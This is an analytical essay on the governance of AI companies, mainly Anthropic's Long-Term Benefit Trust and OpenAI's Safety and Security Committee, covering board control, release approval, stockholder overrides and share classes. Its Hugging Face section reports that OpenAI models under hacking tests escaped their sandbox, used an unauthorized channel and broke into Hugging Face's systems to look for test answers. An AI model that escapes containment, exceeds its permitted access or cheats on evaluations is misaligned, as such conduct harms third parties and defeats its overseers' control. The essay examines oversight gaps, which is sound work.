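The trustees would need replacements ready. They have taken months to find directors in normal times, and candidates might hesitate to join a board in order to remove a famous founder.

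Founders on the board also make secrecy difficult. Daniela Amodei chairs it, according to the Financial Express, so she would normally know its agenda in advance. Both she and her brother would learn of any sudden change of directors. At OpenAI in 2023, the directors kept their plans from Altman, who was on the board, but they did not have to replace any colleagues first.

Because a single holder, the Trust, elects most of the board, Anthropic qualifies for the same Nasdaq exemptions as SpaceX. The Standard reports that Anthropic used one to put Daniela Amodei, a founder and executive, on the nominating committee. The Trust is meant to check the executives, but its control of the board has allowed one of them to help pick candidates for the other seats, though she can't choose the Trust's directors.

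If the board voted to dismiss one of Anthropic's seven co-founders, it could lose the other six and the researchers loyal to them. The seven quit OpenAI as a group and have stayed united since, according to The Straits Times. OpenAI's directors had no successor whom the staff would follow, and Anthropic's directors would have the same problem if every obvious candidate were a co-founder.

During the OpenAI crisis, Anthropic's investors and customers asked Brian Israel, its general counsel, whether the same thing could happen there. He told them it could not, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*. At the time, the Trust had the right to elect one of five directors, so it could not have forced a dismissal. A year later it could elect three, and Israel's answer would have been much less accurate unless the 61% rule protected the chief executive.

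### What the Trust is known to have done

The Trust's public record consists mainly of appointments. In a statement quoted in Advanced Television's *Netflix's Hastings appointed to Anthropic board* (2025), the trustees said they chose Hastings for his leadership experience, his philanthropy and his interest in AI's effects on society. He had served on the boards of Facebook and Microsoft and had just given Bowdoin College $50 million for research on AI and humanity. Shah praised Narasimhan for a career spent "stewarding breakthrough science responsibly". Narasimhan's company, Novartis, can't sell a drug until regulators approve it, so he is used to waiting for test results.

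Investors could easily have picked the same directors as the Trust. They may still be good choices, since directors who have run large companies know how to question a chief executive and are hard to dismiss as naive. But Anthropic's managers welcomed all of them, so the appointments are little evidence of how independent the Trust is. The Trust is not known to have removed a director or elected one whom the founders opposed.

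The trustees also give advice. They often attend board meetings and comment on policy and safety, a person familiar with the matter told Weinberg and Pau. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy*, a 2023 announcement of the company's rules for handling dangerous models, said that the board must consult the Trust before changing those rules, which leaves the decision with the board.

Anthropic relaxed the policy in February 2026. It had been willing to pause work on a potentially dangerous model, but it would no longer do so if a competitor had released one that was as good or better, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Fried and Reiter cite. If the 2023 rule still applied, the trustees gave their opinion first. But they had not yet used their main power to influence the decision, which was to choose a majority of the board. They had been entitled to do so since November 2024, but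 had chosen at most three of the six directors then on the board. A majority chosen by the Trust might also have accepted the change, since a pause at one company achieves less when others carry on.

### The charge that the Trust was powerless

In 2024, AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that the public had no good evidence that the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked. A large enough majority of stockholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent, and Anthropic had not published how large that majority had to be. Amazon and Google might have held much of the stock. Anthropic also had not said who the trustees and directors were, or whether the Trust had elected anyone.

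The critic asked Anthropic to publish the trust agreement, promise to announce any changes, and explain what the Trust was doing. An auditor could read the agreement and report on it if the company wanted to keep the text private. The critic objected mainly to the secrecy and did not claim that the Trust should have as much power as possible.

Later disclosures answered several of these points. The certificate of incorporation, which the same critic obtained from Delaware in June 2024, gave voting thresholds for changing the Trust's rights and dates for its seats. Anthropic has since announced new trustees and directors. The Trust has used its right to elect a majority, and the company kept that right when it sold shares to the public, when investors might have demanded its removal. It is now hard to argue that the Trust is powerless on paper.

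A commenter on the original article distinguished governance that is ineffective by design from governance that is ineffective in practice. There is still little evidence on whether the Trust is ineffective in practice, because there has been no known dispute between the trustees and the founders. The critic also worried that stockholders could influence the trustees merely by having the power to override them. Such influence would leave no public trace, because trustees who feared an override would avoid the dispute.

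In early October 2026 the trust agreement was still private, so outsiders could not check how many trustees must agree before the Trust removes a director, or whether it must warn the company first. The critic's question about why the first election took until May 2024, and how the trustees chose Kreps, also remained unanswered after the certificate became available. An account of how the trustees find candidates, and whether the company has ever objected to one, would be better evidence of their independence than the names of the people they appointed.

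## Power to delay or block an AI model's release

The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board can stop an AI model's release without removing anyone. Anthropic's trustees can't block a release, though they receive notice of some decisions and give advice on others. They can also choose new directors, but finding them has taken months, and a company can release a model in a day.

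Stopping one release is also a much smaller step than dismissing a chief executive. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees signed a letter threatening to leave after the board removed Altman in 2023, but few people would resign over a three-week delay to a model.

### How the committee gained power over releases

OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 to make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). Sam Altman, the chief executive, was one of its first members, so he was helping to review safety decisions for which he was responsible.

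Sam Altman left OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee in September 2024. According to Fortune (2024), Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair, and the committee gained the authority to supervise safety evaluations and delay launches. Peters, a reporter at The Verge, listed the other members as Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman. The committee still had four members in November 2025 (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*).

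Paul Christiano joined the committee in September 2026. If nobody has left since, it has five members, and all except Kolter and Christiano also sit on the board of OpenAI Group. Those three could outvote the other two if the committee decides by majority.

The restructuring agreements of October 2025 made the committee part of the Foundation rather than the company. Kolter told O'Brien that the agreements largely confirmed the committee's existing authorities. But they made those authorities harder to withdraw quietly, because the Foundation must now give California's attorney general advance notice of any material change.

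### Approving a release and halting one

The California Attorney General's memorandum requires a contract between the Foundation and OpenAI Group that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can also order the company to reduce a risk, if necessary by halting a release. Delaware's attorney general obtained the same power to halt releases, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*.

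A right to approve releases is stronger than a power to halt them, because the company can't release a model until the committee approves it. If the committee can only order a halt, the release goes ahead unless the members act in time, which may be hard for part-time directors with other jobs.

The word "effective" makes it hard to tell how strong OpenAI's version is. The company may need formal approval before each launch, or it may only have promised not to launch a model over an objection. The memorandum describes the right as consistent with earlier practice, but OpenAI has not published an account of that practice. Cadena 3's *OpenAI incorpora a un destacado investigador crítico de la IA*, which draws on TechCrunch's reporting, says the committee makes the final decision on whether OpenAI releases a new model.

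The committee oversees the decisions OpenAI's leaders make about safeguards under the *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. An internal group of managers called the Safety Advisory Group first recommends safeguards for a model, and the leaders then accept or reject the recommendations.

The attorneys general made clear that the committee can halt a release even when the model falls within the framework's permitted risk thresholds. Without that term, OpenAI could have limited the committee's power by rewriting the thresholds. By September 2026 OpenAI had not updated the framework for 17 months, and Not For Private Gain noted that the framework still didn't mention the committee's power to halt a release.

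### The rule that only the mission counts

On safety and security issues, OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation bars the company's directors and the committee's members from the usual balancing of the mission against stockholders' interests.

Suppose a model could help criminals attack hospitals' computers, and fixing the problem would take two months and cost the company $2 billion in sales. An ordinary public benefit corporation's directors could weigh the lost sales against the danger and defend either releasing the model or delaying it. OpenAI's certificate of incorporation would require its directors to ignore the stockholders' loss. This also protects the directors if they choose the delay, because a stockholder who complained about the lost sales would be objecting to what the certificate requires.

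A director can still argue that making money serves the mission, for example because sales pay for safety research or because a delay would let a less careful competitor take the lead. Such arguments can be sincere, and Anthropic's founders made a similar one. The rule prevents a director from defending a release on the grounds that it would raise the share price, but it does little to restrain a director who believes that OpenAI's growth is good for humanity.

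The rule also applies only once somebody has classified a question as one of safety or security. Kolter told O'Brien that the committee's work covers weapons and cyberattacks but also chatbots' effects on mental health. Military work is harder to classify. OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon in February 2026, and Not For Private Gain has asked whether the committee reviewed the contract. If managers treat such a contract as ordinary business, the directors can consider the revenue, and the committee may never see the contract.

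### Which texts remain unpublished

OpenAI has not published either of the two documents that define the committee's powers. One is a written consent by the Foundation's board, dated 15 September 2024. The California memorandum quotes a single phrase from it, about overseeing safety practices in "model development and deployment". The other is the contract that contains the approval right. OpenAI had to send it to California's attorney general, but Not For Private Gain found in September 2026 that the company had disclosed nothing about it, including whether it was still in force.

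Outsiders therefore don't know how many members must agree to block a release, or how long the company has to wait for an answer. They also can't tell whether managers could appeal to the Foundation's full board, most of whose members are also company directors.

Managers may speak more openly about a model's flaws if the committee keeps its discussions private, and disclosing some of those flaws would help attackers. Neither reason justifies withholding the committee's rules, which presumably contain no technical secrets.

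### Two formal requests for delay

In November 2025 Kolter would not tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever stopped or changed a release, but he answered under oath on 12 May 2026, in the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to the transcript quoted in Not For Private Gain, he said the committee had "sort of formally requested a delay" twice. On many other occasions it had asked for information or more data before its final review, and this had also delayed a model. Kolter said the company had not pushed back.

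This is the best public evidence that an outside body has restrained a leading AI company. But Kolter did not say which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. A week's delay to finish paperwork would be much weaker evidence than a three-month delay to fix a dangerous flaw. He also had a reason to present the committee as effective, since he chairs it and the trial was partly about whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission.

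The lack of resistance from managers could mean that they respect the committee, or that it has never asked them to give up much. The committee is not known to have refused a release that the chief executive strongly wanted.

The committee's strength is hard to judge from the small number of formal requests, because managers who know it can block a launch have a reason to fix problems before they ask for approval. A question from Kolter may be enough to make them run another test, so the informal delays may have mattered more than the two formal ones.

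### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with many of the usual safeguards switched off. The models got out of their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face had reported an attack by an AI agent.

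OpenAI had earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams noticed a model communicating through an unauthorized channel and found cases of forbidden internet access. The leaders who dealt with a related failure in early July didn't know how serious these findings were, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and the company resumed testing within days. OpenAI admits that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings contributed to the incident.

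Nothing public shows whether the Safety and Security Committee heard any of these warnings. It could easily have missed them, because its main chance to examine a model is the review before release. The model mainly responsible for the break-in was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so it would not have had that review.

The committee probably still had the formal authority to act. Its authority covers the development of models as well as their release, and an order to reduce risk could presumably include pausing a test. But an internal experiment, unlike a launch, doesn't give the company a reason to come to the committee.

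After the break-in, OpenAI said it was regularly briefing the committee on new security controls, which were slowing its research. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the committee was overseeing the company's review of the incident. These statements show that managers kept the committee informed, but they don't describe any decision the committee made.

OpenAI also paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and held back its largest planned training run for longer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) presents both as the company's own choices and does not mention the committee.

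The release of the next model, Astra, raised the same question. OpenAI had concluded that Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. This made it the first model to reach "Critical", the highest level of hacking ability in the company's framework. The framework was supposed to set out safeguards for such a model before one existed, but according to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI had not yet updated the framework when it announced Astra's rating.

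On 1 September, OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release and now considered the safeguards sufficient. The report again did not mention the committee. OpenAI released the model two days later, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

If the committee has the last word on releases, it presumably approved Astra and may have demanded the delays. But managers may instead have made every decision and told the committee afterward. The result was the same for users in September 2026, but managers can end a pause they chose whenever they change their minds, and should have to satisfy the committee before ending one it ordered. OpenAI could have settled the question by adding a sentence about the committee's decision. According to Cadena 3, Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent incidents by the time Christiano joined.

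### Notice and advice at Anthropic

Anthropic's trustees have weaker powers over individual decisions. Their right to five days' notice of certain major transactions covered transferring a sufficiently capable model, but probably not an ordinary product launch, because customers use the model without receiving a copy.

| Power over a decision | Who holds it | What happens if the holder does nothing |
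|---|---|---|
| Approval | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, under an unpublished contract | The company has to wait |
| Ordering a halt | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The release goes ahead |
| Notice | Anthropic's Trust, for certain major transactions | The transaction goes ahead |
| Advice | Anthropic's Trust | The company decides alone |

Five days' notice gives the trustees enough time to call the directors and object, but almost certainly not enough to recruit new directors, unless the trustees already have candidates ready. Notice therefore works best when the directors already share the trustees' concerns.

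The trustees also can't stop a decision by advising against it, even if they do so in time. Under a duty announced in 2023, the board had to consult the Trust before changing the Responsible Scaling Policy. The trustees were therefore consulted on the rules for dangerous models, but the duty did not cover decisions about individual models.

The Financial Times has reported that trustees encouraged a limited release of Claude Mythos, one of Anthropic's most capable models. This is the clearest known case of the Trust trying to influence a release. Anthropic's managers may have wanted to limit the release anyway, so the case is a weak test of the Trust's influence. A launch that the founders wanted and the trustees opposed would be a better test.

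Advice from the trustees should still carry more weight than a consultant's, because they can remove a majority of the board. But they would probably hesitate to replace directors over one launch date. With no milder threat available, they may find it hard to win a smaller argument, such as whether to spend another month on tests.

The safety and risk committee of Anthropic's board, whose members in October 2026 were Narasimhan and Liddell, can question managers more often than the trustees can. But its members are company directors, so they must balance safety against stockholders' interests, which members of OpenAI's committee must disregard. Neither Narasimhan nor Liddell is a specialist in AI safety, and a board committee normally has only the authority that the full board gives it.

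### Where the overseers get their information

Even the strongest of these powers is useless if its holder doesn't know about the problem. Most of what overseers know comes from the managers they are supposed to check. A manager who wants an early release can describe a test result as minor, or not mention it.

OpenAI's agreement with California is meant to address this by making Kolter an observer on the company's board and its committees. But he is entitled only to information that reaches the board. In the Hugging Face case, the warning from May did not even reach the leaders handling the problem in July, so they could not have passed it on to Kolter.

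The committee would need its own staff inside the company to find such warnings. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy group Encode, told O'Brien in 2025 that he was cautiously optimistic about the committee, particularly if it could hire staff. Ten months later Calvin co-wrote Not For Private Gain's review, which found no public sign that the committee had any. A small staff could read incident reports and talk to researchers every week, which part-time directors are unlikely to do.

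Outside evaluators could also help. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company began working in November 2026 with four organizations, including METR and Apollo Research, that will independently evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Their findings would be most useful to the committee if the evaluators reported them to it directly rather than through managers.

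Christiano's appointment also helps because he has spent years on the technical problem of controlling AI, so he should be better at noticing a missing test or a weak explanation. In his statement on joining, he wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The committee he joined is difficult to judge by that standard, because almost everything known about its decisions comes from one witness at a trial.

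### A promise to stop competing

The OpenAI Charter commits OpenAI to stop competing with and start assisting any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before it does. This goes much further than delaying a release. The commitment is meant to prevent a race in which each company neglects safety because it fears losing. The Charter gives the example of a project with a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

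The California memorandum requires OpenAI Group to publish the Charter and describes it as the principles the company will use to carry out its mission. But neither document names a person or committee that can declare that a competitor meets the Charter's conditions and tell the company to stop competing with it.

The Safety and Security Committee could perhaps keep halting OpenAI's releases, which would satisfy part of the promise to stop competing. But its right to approve or block the company's actions doesn't let it force OpenAI to offer its researchers and computers to a competitor. The Foundation could do more by appointing directors willing to keep the promise, though it would first have to decide that the time had come to keep it.

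That decision would be easy to avoid. OpenAI's managers would have an interest in finding that a competitor wasn't careful enough or wasn't close to building AGI. They might also believe that OpenAI was ahead, in which case the promise wouldn't apply. Not For Private Gain cites an August 2026 interview in which Altman predicted that before 2027 OpenAI would have a system he considered AGI, at least for its own use.

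In November 2023, OpenAI's directors briefly considered a merger with Anthropic. The merger would have ended the competition between the two companies, but the idea arose from the crisis over Altman's dismissal.

Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that it still stands by the promise and explain how it has prepared to keep it. OpenAI could begin by naming who decides. The Safety and Security Committee would be a reasonable choice, since its members are not allowed to consider stockholders' losses, but it would need a new power to make the company act.

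## How the checks can be amended, overridden or diluted

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, and Anthropic's Trust can choose most of the company's directors. These powers come from a handful of documents, and anyone with enough votes to amend the documents can take the powers away. Anthropic's founders designed the Trust so that a large enough majority of stockholders could do this without the trustees' consent. OpenAI's stockholders have no such right, but the OpenAI Foundation can choose to give up its powers.

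### The stockholder override before Anthropic's listing

Anthropic created Class T stock by amending its certificate of incorporation at the close of a funding round, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Another amendment could therefore remove it.

The Trust's designers provided three ways to change the arrangement. The trustees and the stockholders could agree on a change. The trustees and the directors could also agree on one until the Trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board. Finally, a large majority of stockholders could make a change without the trustees. Critics call this stockholder override a kill switch, while Morley and colleagues describe it as "a kind of failsafe" that protects investors from the trustees.

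The designers wanted the required majority to grow over time. In the early years, when nobody knew how the trustees would behave, investors could correct a mistake fairly easily. Later there would be more experience to rely on, and the technology would be more powerful, so the company would have a stronger reason to bind itself.

*Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* quotes the thresholds that applied before the listing. Stockholders could meet them with either a very large share of all votes or separate approval from three groups.

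| Whose approval | Until November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Either: all stock with general votes | 75% | 85% |
| Or: the founders' voting common stock, | More than half | 75% |
| and the Series A preferred stock, sold to early investors, | More than half | 50% |
| and the other preferred stock with general votes | More than half | 75% |
| In both cases: the board of directors | 75% | 75% |

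Neither the Trust's Class T stock nor non-voting preferred stock counted toward the 75% or 85% thresholds. Amazon and Google held no voting shares by late 2025, so they could not have helped abolish the Trust. AI Lab Watch had feared they might.

Anthropic had said that the required majorities would increase as the Trust's power phased in. The Trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board in November 2024, but the higher thresholds did not take effect until a year later. During that year, stockholders could still use the lower thresholds to remove the trustees' power to choose directors, even though that power had fully phased in.

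The board's role is harder to reconcile with the idea of a failsafe. On a board of seven, 75% means six directors, so at least three of the four elected by the Trust would have had to vote to weaken it. The trustees could have replaced any director who planned to do so. If the trustees had gone wrong, the directors they elected could have blocked an amendment meant to correct the problem.

The explanation may lie in the trust agreement, which sets out the trustees' duties and was private when those thresholds applied. Stockholders who could amend that agreement might not need to amend the certificate, because new terms could change who the trustees were or how they had to vote while the Trust kept its Class T stock. The LessWrong post on the certificate concluded that most of the stockholders' power over the Trust probably came from this agreement. It also described a clause that seemed to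 protect the holder of Class T stock for as long as the stock existed. But it suspected that this was a misreading, because another clause explained how to amend the same rights.

### Five classes of shares

Anthropic reorganized its stock for the November 2026 listing. The table follows Financial Express, which drew on the amended prospectus.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Right to profits |
|---|---|---|---|
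| A | Public investors, the founders and other stockholders | One per share | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
| F | Founder LLC, which holds the only share | 50.1% of the total on general matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners | None, with some legal exceptions | Yes |
| T | The Trust, which holds the only share | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |

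In its prospectus, Anthropic called this a new structure with no direct precedent among public companies, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*.

For each stockholder vote, Anthropic gives the Class F share however many votes it needs to make up 50.1% of the total, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, which cites the final prospectus. The founders could therefore sell most of their stock and still control general votes through Founder LLC. Issuing new shares to investors or employees does not reduce that control either.

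Four of the seven founders can normally decide how Founder LLC votes, so Dario and Daniela Amodei need at least two of the others. Some decisions require a larger majority. If the founders can't reach a majority, Founder LLC generally splits its Class F votes in the same proportions as the Class A votes. For example, if one founder had left and the other six split three to three over a proposal with 70% of the Class A votes in favor, Founder LLC would cast 70% of its votes in favor and 30% against, so the Class A holders would in effect decide.

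The listing may also have weakened the Trust's control of the board. According to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the Trust elects three of the seven directors directly, and other stockholders, with the founders in the majority, elect three. The Trust nominates the seventh, but the board's nominating committee, which Head Topics expects the founders to control, must consent before that director can join or be removed.

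If that account is right, the founders can't choose the seventh director, but they can reject candidates until the Trust offers one they accept, and they can protect a director whom the trustees want to replace. The Trust could then freely fill only three seats, one fewer than the number normally needed to dismiss a chief executive. Other accounts of the prospectus describe the Trust as "generally" able to elect and remove a majority, which leaves room for such an exception.

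The founders could not have made these changes alone. A new certificate normally needs the board's approval, and the Trust had elected about half of the directors serving in October 2026. At least one of the Trust's directors presumably supported the founders' new share.

### When the founders leave

Anthropic takes back Founder LLC's special share, without paying for it, 450 days after the number of eligible founders has stayed below three for 90 consecutive days. For the number to fall that low, at least five of the seven founders would have to leave or lose their eligibility. Two remaining founders who agreed could therefore control general stockholder votes for about a year and a half. Other events, such as the dissolution of Founder LLC, can also end the arrangement.

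After that, the Class A holders decide general matters and elect the directors the Trust does not choose. The Trust keeps its own seats as long as it holds the Class T share. In thezvi's reading of the October filing, the Trust will then run the company, although thezvi thinks it is concerned more with good governance than with AI safety.

Anthropic's board also becomes staggered once the Class F share is gone. According to a Reuters report published by KSL, the directors will form three groups of similar size and serve three-year terms, so only one group faces election each year. Many companies once used this arrangement to resist hostile takeovers, but most large American companies have since switched to electing every director annually.

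While the Trust still elects most of the board, a buyer can't take over by winning the remaining seats, whether or not the terms are staggered. Staggering matters more if the Trust has lost the right to elect that majority. On a board of seven divided into groups of three, two and two, a buyer with a majority of the Class A votes would win at most three seats at the first annual election and would have to wait for the second to gain a majority.

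Staggered terms could also protect directors from the Trust, because Delaware's default rule is that stockholders can remove directors with staggered terms only for cause. Unless Anthropic's certificate makes an exception for the Class T directors, the trustees might have to wait up to three years to replace one who had stopped listening to them but had done nothing improper.

If somebody else acquires Anthropic's Class T stock, the filing says the directors must still follow "provisions relating to our public benefit purpose", even if the new holder has no duty to pursue the company's mission. This offers limited protection, because the new holder could elect directors who usually favor the stockholders when weighing that purpose against profit. The trustees can't sell the share, so the main danger is an amendment or an approved transfer. The old certificate called the threshold for changing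 the Trust's rights the "Transfer Approval Threshold", which suggests that the same majority could approve a transfer.

### How many votes would end the Trust

Each of the seven founders had about 3.2% of the Class A shares after the listing, according to Financial Express, which comes to 22.4% together. A small part of that total is stock options and unvested shares that carry no votes yet.

If ending the Trust still took 85% of the votes, the founders' influence would depend on whether the Class F share counted. If it did, the Class A shares would carry only 49.9% of the votes. The founders' own shares would carry 22.4% of those, or 11.2% of all votes, and the Class F share would add 50.1%.

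| | If Class F does not count | If Class F counts |
|---|---|---|
| Founders' share of the votes | 22.4% | 61.3% |
| Everyone else's share | 77.6% | 38.7% |
| Support the founders would need from the rest to reach 85% | About 81% | About 61% |
| Could the rest reach 85% without any founder? | No | No |

In both cases the founders could stop investors from abolishing the Trust. But if Class F counts, they could also abolish it with the support of a fairly ordinary majority of the other stockholders.

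The old rule measured votes against all outstanding shares, so not voting had the same effect as voting no. If holders of only four-fifths of the other shares voted, the founders would need about 77% of those votes. A campaign to end the Trust would therefore have to persuade many small investors to vote, as well as win over the large funds.

Without Class F, the founders' veto would not be permanent either. They would lose it if their holding fell below 15% of the Class A shares, which would happen if the number of those shares grew by about half while the founders bought none. Issuing new stock to investors and employees would add Class A shares. So would sales by Amazon or Google of their Class N shares, which usually become Class A shares when an unrelated buyer acquires them.

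Donations could reduce the founders' holding much faster. They have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, and if they gave away 80% of their shares, they would have about 4.5% of Class A. But a founder can keep some votes after a donation. Dario Amodei holds proxies to vote 4.6 million shares that belong to donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts. With Class F counted, the founders would keep their veto even if they gave everything away.

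The old certificate supports counting the Class F share. It measured the 85% against all stock "entitled to vote generally" and excluded the Class T stock by name. The Class F share carries a vote on general matters, so it would count if Anthropic kept that wording.

But Anthropic probably rewrote the rule. One of the old routes relied on separate votes by preferred stockholders, who have no class of their own in the new structure. Thezvi also concluded from the October filing that the founders and employees could together overrule the Trust. Under an 85% rule, employees could hardly provide the missing votes with ordinary shares, because they would need almost half of the Class A stock if Class F counted and more than 60% if it didn't.

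The employees' Class E shares offer a better explanation. Popular AI reports that they carry votes on specified protections. If changing the Trust requires the founders' majority and a separate vote of the Class E shares, the founders and employees could do it without public investors' support. That fits thezvi's conclusion and makes the founders' special share important to the override. The 85% figure therefore reliably describes the rule before the listing, but it is a poor basis for predicting who would win a vote now.

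### Changing the bylaws instead

The founders could also weaken the Trust without abolishing it. Stockholders of a Delaware company can amend its bylaws, and Founder LLC has a majority of the votes on general matters. Unless Anthropic's certificate requires a larger vote or protects the board's procedures, four founders might be able to rewrite the bylaws on their own.

They could, for example, adopt a bylaw requiring five of the seven directors to approve the dismissal of a chief executive. The Trust would still elect its directors, but they would need the vote of a director the founders had elected. OpenAI reportedly has a similar bylaw, which requires the approval of two-thirds of its nonemployee directors. A bylaw change also weakened an independent board at the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's.

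Anthropic's directors could presumably try to repeal such a bylaw, but the founders could then adopt it again. A court might also decide that the bylaw conflicted with the certificate. There is no sign that the founders have tried to adopt one, but the possibility shows why the certificate needs to protect a trust from indirect changes as well as from abolition.

### Amending OpenAI's structure

No majority of OpenAI's stockholders can vote the Foundation out, because any amendment that does particular harm to the Class N holder needs the Foundation's written approval.

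The Foundation owned an estimated 22.3% of the ordinary shares after the fundraising of March 2026. If every other stockholder wanted to elect the directors directly, they would have 77.7% of the ordinary votes, more than enough for a normal amendment, but the Foundation could block the change by refusing its approval. At Anthropic, unanimous investors might succeed if the founders joined them.

The protection is much weaker against OpenAI's own directors. If both boards decide by simple majority, six of the nine people who sit on both could vote for an amendment as company directors and then approve it as Foundation directors. Kolter and Christiano could object to the amendment but could not block it.

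The words "particular harm" may also cause disputes. An amendment that cancelled the Class N stock would clearly need the Foundation's approval. It is less clear whether the rule covers a change to the limit on how many directors other stockholders can remove in a year. Lifting that limit looks like a particular harm to the holder of the power to appoint directors, but the investors' lawyer could argue that the stock's own rights had not changed.

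The 2025 restructuring agreements require OpenAI to give the attorneys general 21 days' notice before making certain important changes to its structure. That is long enough for officials to question the directors, ask for documents and object before a change takes effect, although the notice requirement doesn't give them a veto. Anthropic was never a charity, so no attorney general had the same opportunity to demand such terms from it.

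The Foundation's board could also choose to give up the Class N stock, perhaps for respectable reasons. A large payment from investors could fund medical research for decades, and a board that sees the Foundation mainly as a grantmaker could conclude that the money would do more good than the right to appoint the company's directors. But most members of the Foundation's board also serve the company, so they would be deciding whether the Foundation should keep supervising them.

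A stock market listing would not automatically change any of this, although new shares would reduce the Foundation's ordinary stake. If a listing increased OpenAI's share count by a tenth, the Foundation's 22.3% would fall to about 20.3%. To remove a director, other stockholders would then need about 84% of the shares the Foundation doesn't hold, down from 86%.

The larger risk is that OpenAI renegotiates its certificate before selling shares to the public, as Anthropic did. Investors could make a simpler structure a condition of buying, or Altman could ask for a special share like the one Anthropic's founders received. The Foundation would normally have to approve such a share. Altman would have a conflict of interest in that decision, but the eight colleagues who serve with him on both boards would still hold a large majority on the Foundation's board.

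### Who should be able to overrule the trustees

The main argument for letting stockholders amend the Trust is that trustees can be wrong. Anthropic's trustees are not elected, and they might choose incompetent directors, pursue a cause unrelated to AI safety or misunderstand the technology. Without an override, stockholders might have no remedy except a lawsuit.

There is also little experience to learn from, since Fortune (2026) counts only three companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, that have ever given guardians of a mission the power to override investors. Morley and colleagues describe the Trust as a modest experiment, and it would be hard to justify asking investors to fund an experiment that nobody can correct.

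OpenAI's crisis in 2023 partly supports this argument. No stockholder could vote out the directors who had dismissed Altman, so employees and Microsoft used threats and job offers instead. A formal vote would probably have taken longer and given the directors time to explain their reasons. People with enough informal power may overrule a board whether or not the documents allow it, but a legal procedure at least sets a required majority.

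But stockholders can use the same procedure against trustees who are right. Under the old certificate, they needed only enough votes and did not have to show that the trustees had acted foolishly or in bad faith.

Suppose the Trust's directors want to delay a very profitable model for six months and the founders disagree. Investors and employees who own stock would lose money from the delay, and the founders would have the largest block of votes. Everyone with a vote on the Trust's future would then have a reason to side against it. Anthropic warned investors that the interests of the Trust, Founder LLC and the founders may differ from those of other stockholders.

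The founders' votes help protect the Trust if investors start the dispute, because a fund that wanted faster growth could not abolish the Trust over the founders' opposition. The Trust is therefore well protected from outside investors but poorly protected from the founders, who also run the company, so the override weakens it most as a check on them.

A separate employee vote would add some protection. Many of Anthropic's researchers joined because they cared about safety, and they might refuse to help founders who had plainly abandoned the mission. But nearly all of OpenAI's employees sided with Altman in 2023 without having seen the evidence against him. Anthropic's staff might do the same if the founders presented a dispute as a threat to the company's survival.

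Anthropic could exclude the founders' shares from any vote on the Trust, but that would give the decision to investors, whose pressure the Trust was partly meant to resist. Requiring separate majorities of founders, employees and unconnected investors would be safer, because no group could decide for the others. The old certificate used this idea in its three-group route, but it also allowed the 85% vote instead.

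A waiting period would make a hasty override less likely. If stockholders had to approve an override twice, six months apart, the trustees could publish their reasons and anger over a dismissal or a delayed product would have time to fade. Stockholders could still remove trustees who had lost their judgment, but those trustees would keep their powers for six months after the first vote. That would be a serious drawback if they were damaging the company, though Anthropic could reduce it by barring them from replacing directors between the two votes.

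## Who can enforce these documents in court

Anthropic's old certificate of incorporation let stockholders change the Trust with 85% of the votes. Such a threshold protects the Trust only if someone can sue when the company ignores it. That person needs standing, the legal right to bring a particular claim. Without standing, a plaintiff loses before the judge weighs the evidence.

Members of the public generally have no standing to enforce the arrangements at OpenAI or Anthropic, although both companies promise to benefit humanity. The right to sue belongs mainly to stockholders, state officials and the companies themselves.

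| Who can sue | Over what | Whom they would sue | What a court could order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholders above a minimum holding | Failure to balance profit against the public benefit | Directors of Anthropic or OpenAI Group | A change of course, but rarely damages |
| The Trust or the OpenAI Foundation | Interference with the right to choose directors | The company, or a director who refuses to leave | Recognition of the right director |
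| Attorneys general of California and Delaware | Misuse of charitable assets, or a broken promise from 2025 | The OpenAI Foundation, its directors and perhaps OpenAI Group | A halt to a deal, or the return of assets |
| A donor who gave for a specific purpose | Breach of the terms of the gift | The nonprofit and its leaders | The return of money to the charity |
| Anthropic, or a group of its long-term stockholders | Trustees' neglect of the Trust's purpose | The trustees | Compliance with the purpose |

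### Stockholders and the duty to balance

Directors of a public benefit corporation must balance profit against other interests, but under section 365 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, they owe no duty to anyone merely for being a member of the public or being affected by the company's conduct. If criminals used an AI model to attack a hospital, the hospital could perhaps sue the developer for negligence, but it could not sue the directors for giving too little weight to humanity's interests when they approved the model. Anthropic cited this lack of accountability as one reason it created the Trust.

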